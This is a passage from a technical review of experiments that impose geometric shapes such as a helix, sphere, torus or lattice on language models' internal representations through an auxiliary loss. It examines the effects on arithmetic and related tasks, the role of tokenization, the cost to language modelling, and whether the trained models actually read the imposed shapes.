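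Towards the end of learning, the helix loss starts to reduce accuracy. The fine-tuning experiments show this clearly because they start from checkpoints with different abilities. For all four sizes of OLMo-2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the loss helped when plain fine-tuning gave mediocre results and hurt once plain fine-tuning exceeded about 80% accuracy. Averaged over seven kinds of task, the gain was largest, at 11.7 points, where plain fine-tuning reached 50–75%. Where plain fine-tuning exceeded 90%, the loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

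Imposing the helix could also reduce accuracy on sums that were not part of fine-tuning. At 630 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B fine-tuned on two-digit sums scored 57.7% on three-digit sums with the helix and 68.1% without it. With the shuffled helix, it scored 54.6%. Since the correct and shuffled helices did similar damage, the problem at that stage seems to be the constraint rather than the shape.

Hong and colleagues prevented most of the harm by turning the loss off whenever accuracy on the training problems rose above 50%. This shrank the drop in accuracy at the 210-billion-token checkpoint from 3.9 points to 0.5 and kept the full gain at 42 billion tokens.

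*REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image generators, using a loss that aligns a generator's activations with those of a separate vision model. Removing this loss after 400,000 training steps gave better images than keeping it on, while removing it after 100,000 gave worse ones. The alignment loss and the generator's main loss pushed the model in similar directions at first and in partly opposite directions later. Comparing the helix loss with the prediction loss in the same way would show whether they begin to conflict at about the point where the helix loss stops helping.

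### Which tokens to apply it to

The loss works when it acts on the numbers being added. In pretraining on data that was 7% arithmetic, average accuracy was 88.9% when the loss acted on the numbers inside the problems and 88.2% when it acted on separate short prompts containing only a number.

The loss also worked when applied only to numbers in web text, such as years or quantities, and never to the addition problems. With 2% arithmetic in the training data, this raised average accuracy by 43.5 points in the model with 190 million parameters, and by 13.0 points in the smallest model after its longer training. This is the most promising result for practical use, because developers could apply such a loss to ordinary training data without having to find the arithmetic in it.

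By contrast, imposing a helix for the sum at the token where the model predicts the answer hurt accuracy. In an earlier set of runs with two-digit numbers, it lowered average accuracy from 63.9% to 31.9%. This is surprising, since GPT-J forms a helix for the sum at that token on its own. However, when Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 on weekdays and months, imposing a circle for the answer at the answer token improved accuracy, while the same circle with the answers in the wrong order lowered it.

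One possible explanation is depth. The circle for the answer acted three quarters and seven eighths of the way through the network, whereas the pretraining loss normally acts in layers 2 and 4 of 6. At layer 2, the loss may require the model to represent the sum before it can compute it. Moving the helix for the sum to the last layer would test this.

### The geometry comes before the ability

A model can form a rough geometry long before it can use it, which is partly why the loss can help a model that already has one. Hong and colleagues tracked both the geometry and the ability to use it in OLMo-2-7B. They measured the geometry by how well a linear probe could recover each item's target coordinates from prompts such as "The month of March", and the ability with questions such as which month comes three months after March.

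| Concepts | Geometry reaches half its final level | Ability reaches half its final level |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and number words | 4–21 billion tokens | 84–210 billion tokens |
| Ordinals, months and hours | 4–21 billion tokens | 630 billion–3.9 trillion tokens |

The model therefore trains on at least thirty times as much text before it can step through the months reasonably well. In Chaudhari's line-breaking network, by contrast, the curve and the ability appeared together. That network had a single task, while a language model can learn the order of the months from word statistics long before it learns to count with them.

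The measurement shows that the information was readable early, but not that it already had the right shape, since Hong and colleagues found that probes could often recover the coordinates of a wrong shape almost as well. The order of events also doesn't show that the later ability depends on the earlier geometry.

In two other studies, models changed internally before their behaviour changed. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave OLMo-2-7B lists of facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and then asked about one of the people. By 42 billion tokens of training, the activations were organized by whether the question concerned the first fact or the second, but the model did not yet answer reliably.

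Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for an even earlier sign in two Pythia models. They trained probes for 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, and measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to changes in the directions the probes used. They subtracted the same measure for probes trained on random labels. The resulting sensitivity had its first clear peak before the probes improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The comparison is slightly biased towards this order, because it uses the earliest peak in one curve and the steepest rise in the other. None of the properties involved arithmetic, but the measure could help researchers choose when to apply a geometric loss.

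### How much of the gain digit tokens provide

OLMo-2 takes its vocabulary from the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), so every whole number up to 999 is a single token. The model therefore receives 47 as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn that it is four tens and seven units. The helix provides this place value, as does using a separate token for each digit.

Hong and colleagues compared the two in the smallest model, with 7% arithmetic and two-digit numbers:

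| Numbers | Geometric loss | Tokens needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number tokens | No | 205 million |
| Whole-number tokens | Yes | 37–41 million |
| Digit tokens | No | 31 million |
| Digit tokens | Yes | 20–33 million |

Models trained on digit tokens alone did slightly better than models trained on whole-number tokens with a geometric loss. Adding the loss to digit tokens helped little. Other codes that provide place value also worked. With numbers up to 999, a separate circle for each digit raised average accuracy to 84.9%, close to the helix's 88.2%. Much of the benefit in pretraining therefore comes from separating the digits, and less from the helix itself.

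Digit tokens and the helix may help for different reasons, however. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit sums, with different tokens for the input and the output. Digit tokens mattered mainly in the output, where the model has to predict one digit at a time. The helix changes how the model represents the numbers it receives. Training a language model with digit tokens only in its output, once with the helix and once without, would show whether the two benefits add up.

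The helix could therefore be more useful in some model families than in others. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use a token for each digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. Developers who can choose a tokenizer can get most of the same benefit in arithmetic more easily that way. The geometric loss is more useful when they want to keep an existing tokenizer or when the concept has no digits, as with months, though there is much less evidence for such concepts.

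### Longer training and the cost to language modelling

The advantage shrinks as training continues. When the smallest model trained on 1.2 billion tokens instead of 300 million, its gain from the helix fell from about 51 points to 16.5. With the helix, it first reached 90% accuracy 2.1 times sooner than the plain model, but it settled above that level only 1.1 to 1.2 times sooner. The helix mostly helps the model learn sooner what the plain model also learns with enough examples.

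The loss also makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. Hong and colleagues measure this in bits per byte, the average amount of information the model lacks about each byte of text. At each model's best learning rate, the figure was 0.6–0.9% higher after 300 million tokens, but they could not detect a difference after 1.2 billion. Starting the web-text loss at the first step instead of at 5% of training made the increase about eight times as large. They also ran five general benchmarks on the 505-million-parameter model. When the loss acted only from 5% to 40% of training, the one clear decline was 0.63 points, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When it acted on web text from the first step, scores on all five were 1.1 to 3.3 points lower, although the learning rate wasn't tuned for that setting.

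These drawbacks were measured in models with at most 1.07 billion parameters, trained on at most 1.2 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text that OLMo-2-7B was trained on. The larger OLMo-2 models received the helix only during short fine-tuning runs. All the arithmetic was synthetic and came in a few fixed formats. A model trained on trillions of tokens without the helix would have far more time to catch up on common sums, so the helix would be most likely to make a lasting difference for numbers or concepts that remain rare in the training text, though nobody has tested this at full scale.

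## Whether models trained with imposed shapes read them

The helix loss makes small models learn to add several times faster, but this doesn't show that the finished model uses the helix. It may rely on another representation or on a second copy of each number. It is easy to produce a shape that the model doesn't use. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) took a classifier that predicts whether the person in a photograph is smiling, appended another attribute of the face to its activations, and made the last step ignore that attribute. A probe could then read the attribute directly, but the classifier's predictions stayed exactly the same.

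Hong and colleagues also tested more directly whether the models use the shapes. They edited the positions of numbers in trained models, gave some numbers positions that the models could not have learned from arithmetic problems, and removed parts of the activations in models trained with six shapes at once.

### Editing the helix after training

In OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues fitted a helix to the activations of the numbers being added, then edited the fitted part of the activation in one layer. Moving a number to a different number's point on the helix ruined accuracy wherever the model could add. At the 210-billion-token checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 49% to 2%, while a random edit of the same size had no effect. The model therefore reads the numbers from this subspace. Their description of these edits doesn't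 mention the helix loss, so this is evidence about a helix found in the model rather than one imposed during training. They report that the model stopped giving the right answers, but not whether it answered as if it had received the other number.

Moving each number to its own ideal point on the helix after training raised accuracy by 2 points at best, and more capable models lost more accuracy. The edit probably fails because the later layers have learned to read each number where it actually lies. In toy network B, we could rearrange the weekdays without harm only because we also gave the scoring step their new positions. Pulling numbers towards the same helix points during training does speed up learning, probably because training can change the later layers along with the positions.

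An edit of this kind can still reduce errors on numbers whose embeddings lie far from where they should. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained a probe that recovered the value of nearly every number up to 999 from its embedding in Llama 3 1B. It failed for 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted only these four embeddings so that the probe could read them, errors on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. They call the experiment's scale anecdotal. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, also report that making number representations more regular after training can reduce arithmetic errors.

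Todd and colleagues investigated why copying their improved circles into the original Llama had barely changed its accuracy on months. They found the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most at layer 18. Copying the fine-tuned model's values along these directions into the original raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 68.9%, close to that of the fine-tuned model. Replacing those values with their average over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%, while averaging over questions with the same number of months to add gave only 22.2%. The loss had acted on circles for the starting month and the number of months, and the model had encoded their sum more clearly elsewhere in the activation. Todd and colleagues may also have copied the circles too late, since Llama combines the two inputs in layer 18.

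The circles seem to matter during training. Accuracy fell to 10.2% when the loss pulled values towards the wrong points on the circles in their original planes, but only to 28.4% when it imposed correctly ordered circles in random planes. One would expect this difference if the model reads the original planes.

### Numbers that no problem contains

In a more direct test of an imposed helix, Hong and colleagues trained models with 53 million parameters on web text and addition problems. They excluded 54 numbers from the training problems, six from each hundred between 100 and 999, though these numbers could still appear in the web text. The table shows accuracy on problems that add one of the excluded numbers between 700 and 999.

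| Where the helix loss acts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, in the four main settings | 1.7–5.0% |
| Nowhere, in the best of all settings tried | 11.3% |
| On the numbers inside the addition problems | 3.8% |
| On the embeddings of all numbers, until training ends | 98.9% |

The third row shows that the model did not put the missing numbers in their places on the helix, even though the other numbers formed a good one. In the fine-tuning experiments with OLMo-2, by contrast, left-out numbers benefited even when the loss excluded them, presumably because pretraining had already given them rough positions.

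The last row implies that the model applies some common rule to positions on the helix. If it had learned every number as an unrelated label, it couldn't use a new one. The number 742, for example, has the same angle as 312 on the period-10 circle and nearly the same angle as 741 on the period-1,000 circle. This result goes beyond the first strength of use, but it doesn't show whether the model adds by turning the circles.

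In another set of runs, the loss gave each left-out number the coordinates of a number that did occur in the problems. If 742 received the coordinates of 815, for instance, the model should answer 915 when asked for 742 + 100. In seven of eight runs, the models answered 94–99% of the problems as if they contained the other number, and in the eighth, 44%. However, the wrong coordinates were in place throughout most of training, not inserted into a finished model, and the two numbers' embeddings became almost identical, with a cosine of 0.97, so the model could hardly distinguish them. Scattered points would also pass this test. The 98.9% is therefore better evidence that the arrangement matters, while these runs mainly confirm that the loss determines which number the model receives.

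Hong and colleagues conclude that the loss supplies the values of the left-out numbers rather than helping the model discover them. The values also last only while something in training maintains them. In an earlier batch of runs, accuracy on the left-out numbers reached 94% while the loss was on. Within about 2,000 steps after the loss was turned off, further training had overwritten the numbers' coordinates and accuracy fell. None of the training problems contained these numbers, so learning to add did not keep their coordinates in place.

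A loss can also supply the structure of a whole task. Hong and colleagues taught a one-layer transformer to add and subtract 125 vectors, training it on only 6.7% of the possible problems. Without a geometric loss, it did not learn the task in any of the 28 settings they tried, with five runs each. With a loss that pulled the vectors' embeddings towards their coordinates, all five runs reached 95% accuracy on new problems, although one did so only intermittently. Using random or shuffled coordinates in the loss did not work. The network still had to learn to use the coordinates, but the loss specified the correct ones for every vector, and adding or subtracting them gives the answer.

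### Six shapes in one model

In their largest experiment on combining shapes, Hong and colleagues imposed six at once on a model while it learned six tasks alongside ordinary text. For cities and countries, the task was to identify which of two places is closer to a third. The other tasks were forms of addition and subtraction.

A physical dimension here is a list of three exponents, each −1, 0 or 1. If they stand for length, mass and time, speed is (1, 0, −1). Multiplying a speed by a time, (0, 0, 1), gives a length, (1, 0, 0). The torus, a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, holds pairs of remainders after division by 6, with one circle for each remainder in the pair. For example, (4, 5) + (3, 2) = (1, 1). The grid holds pairs of whole numbers from −2 to 2. The dimensions, remainder pairs and grid points all appeared as made-up words, so the model could learn their meaning only from the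 problems and the losses.

The table gives accuracy on new problems, averaged over training, for models with 53 million parameters. The last column compares accuracy at the end of training, in percentage points. The losses were active from 5% to 40% of the way through training.

| Concept | Imposed shape | Without the losses | With all six | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Helix | 23.6% | 70.5% | +33.9 |
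| Physical dimensions | 3 × 3 × 3 lattice | 47.3% | 81.2% | +30.7 |
| Cities | Sphere | 86.3% | 92.6% | +3.7 |
| Countries | Sphere | 89.3% | 95.1% | +3.7 |
| Pairs of remainders | Torus | 63.0% | 85.0% | −3.0 |
| Pairs of small numbers | 5 × 5 grid | 41.0% | 60.6% | −1.6 |

Averaged over training, all six concepts gained in each of the eight runs, even though the model trained without the losses used the best learning rate for each concept. In models with 1.07 billion parameters, the gain was still 49.9 points for numbers and 45.0 for dimensions.

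These gains are less impressive than they look because five of the six targets contain the answers. A city's position on the sphere determines its distance from every other city, and adding the coordinates of two dimensions gives the coordinates of the answer. Hong and colleagues therefore say only that the model uses structure it is given. They make an exception for numbers, although their experiment with left-out numbers shows that a helix can also supply facts the model would not otherwise learn.

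The main comparison also has no shuffled control, but separate runs that imposed one shape at a time include one for cities and countries. The correct sphere raised average accuracy on cities by 4.1 points, while a shuffled sphere, with the cities in the wrong places, lowered it by 13.3. The shuffled sphere gives the right answer to only about half of the questions, so a model that read its answers straight from it would have scored about 50%. These models scored much higher, so they must also have relied on what they learned from the problems. Checking whether their mistakes match the wrong answers the shuffled sphere would give would show how much they read from it.

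### A code that dimensions share with the torus

The losses for the torus and the grid also helped with dimensions. Averaged over training, the model with all six losses scored 13.5 points higher on dimensions than a model with only the dimensions loss. Without the torus and grid losses, this advantage fell to 1.5 points. The advantage disappeared when the torus and grid targets were shuffled, even though the model fitted the shuffled targets closely. The benefit therefore depends on the right geometry, not just on extra losses. This is plausible because all three tasks require adding coordinates separately.

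To find out whether the model uses one code for several tasks, Hong and colleagues averaged the activations for each torus answer at the token where the model has to answer. Before layer 5 of 6, they removed the three main directions in which these averages differ, replacing that part of the activation with its average. Accuracy on questions about dimensions then fell by 45.6 and 43.9 points in two runs with all six losses, and by 5.0 and 1.5 points in two runs with only the dimensions loss.

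This is good evidence that the model reads a shared code. The researchers found the directions using torus answers alone, and the two tasks share no made-up words. If the model stored its dimension answers in separate directions, removing the torus directions should have done no more damage than removing any others. The test also measures the model's own answers, not a probe's.

But the drop of about 45 points overstates the damage specific to the torus, because removing any part that contains a lot of the variation in the activations does harm. Hong and colleagues used random directions, and directions from shuffled torus answers, to estimate that the amount of variation alone would account for a loss of about 33 points. That leaves 13.1 and 10.5 points specific to the torus. The equivalent figure for the city and country directions was at most 5 points. The estimate is rough, and the two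 kinds of model could also differ partly because the torus directions contain less of the variation when only the dimensions loss is used.

The dependence seems to be mutual. Removing the directions for dimension answers lowered accuracy on the torus by 44 and 45 points in models trained with all six losses, compared with 7 and 10 points in models trained with the dimensions loss alone. In this test, however, only 2 to 6 points exceeded the drop expected from shuffled torus answers. Hong and colleagues call these tests exploratory because they chose them after seeing earlier results and ran them on only two pairs of models.

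A better test of whether the model reads positions on the lattice would be to replace this part of the activation for one dimension answer with the same part for another, and check whether the model gives the other answer.

### After the loss stops

Results after the six losses stopped varied by concept. For numbers, two thirds of the average gain came afterward. On the torus, accuracy peaked at 98.2% around the time the losses stopped and ended at 90.4%. When Hong and colleagues kept the losses on until the end, accuracy finished between 91.4% and 99.8% on all six concepts.

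The imposed geometry faded most clearly in models trained for longer with only the dimensions loss. While that loss was on, their arrangement of the dimensions had a CKA of 0.96–0.98 with the lattice, and they did about as well on new questions as the model with all six losses. After it was turned off, the CKA fell to 0.75–0.79 and accuracy on new questions dropped, though the models still answered nearly all the training questions correctly.

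It would be natural to conclude that the models needed the lattice and failed when it faded. A comparison with other models makes this less clear. The accuracies here are for the strictest set of new questions about dimensions:

| Geometric losses | Length of training | Accuracy | CKA with the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, until 40% of training | Normal | 77.3% | 0.97 |
| Dimensions only, until 40% of training | Four times as long | 29.5% | 0.75–0.79 |
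| None | Four times as long | 78.1% | 0.53 |

The model with the worst match was as accurate as the one with the best match. A model can therefore learn this task well without arranging the dimensions in a neat lattice. (The two longer settings had only two runs each.)

A linear probe may still recover every coordinate when CKA is lower, so a lower CKA also doesn't mean that the information is gone. At the end of two normal-length runs with only the dimensions loss, a probe recovered the lattice coordinates of the first dimension in a question, with an R² of at least 0.96.

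The probe could recover the correct answer's coordinates from the last two layers even when the model answered wrongly. A linear probe could in principle add the coordinates of the two inputs by itself, so Hong and colleagues tested whether the activation held information about the answer beyond what they could already get from the inputs. The probe still recovered much of this additional information, with an R² of 0.53–0.97. Only a rescaling and the scoring of possible words follow these layers, so the correct position was available just before the output, but the model failed to turn it into the right word.

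At that point the geometry has little effect on the model's answers, although the researchers did not edit the output step to confirm where the failure occurs. It may occur because these models use the same list of numbers to represent a word in the input and to score it as an answer. Once the dimensions loss stops, those lists can drift, and the position of the correct answer may no longer give the right word the highest score.

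Whether a shape lasts is therefore a poor test of whether the model uses it. A shape can fade because the model never needed it, or because the training problems do too little to preserve a shape the model does use. The second case happened with the left-out numbers, which the model could add only while their coordinates were in place. A shape the model doesn't use could also last if nothing in training disturbs it.

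An imposed shape may also have effects that outlast the ability it was meant to support. After the losses stopped, Hong and colleagues removed all torus and grid problems from training, and accuracy on those tasks fell to at most 3.2% within about 400 steps. But at the end of training, the model still had 77% of its advantage on dimensions over a model trained with only the dimensions loss. The shared code could explain this, but Hong and colleagues didn't run the ablation on these models.

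### Shapes that fit without helping

None of the targets that Hong and colleagues tried improved accuracy on multiplication problems in the training format. At the usual strength of the loss, the targets lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 20.3 points, and the shuffled targets lowered it the most.

Hong and colleagues tested 36 concepts, fine-tuning two checkpoints for each. Only numbers and months gained reliably on tasks where the target gives just the order of the items. Numbers gained 41.6 points at the earlier checkpoint, partly because the model fitted the training problems faster.

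Eight other combinations improved reliably, all on tasks that compare distance or similarity. For these tasks, at least 99% of the answers to new questions followed from the targets, while at most 12.5% followed from the training problems. Nearly all of the improvement was on questions whose answers did not follow from the training problems. The models could have read those answers from the imposed positions, or the loss could have helped them recall facts they had already learned.

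In about 50 of the 72 combinations, the model without a geometric loss was too good or too bad at the task for the result to be much evidence about the shape. For example, weekdays were too hard at both checkpoints, and ranking animals by weight was too easy.

The failure with the alphabet is more informative. Placing the letters on a line lowered accuracy on questions about which letter comes a given number of steps after another, by 13.8 points at one checkpoint and 10.2 at the other. In the four combinations with reliable losses, the shuffled target did just as much harm, so the damage came from constraining the activations, not from choosing the wrong shape. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignored the line. Moving one letter to another's position on the line would show whether the model's answer changes to match.
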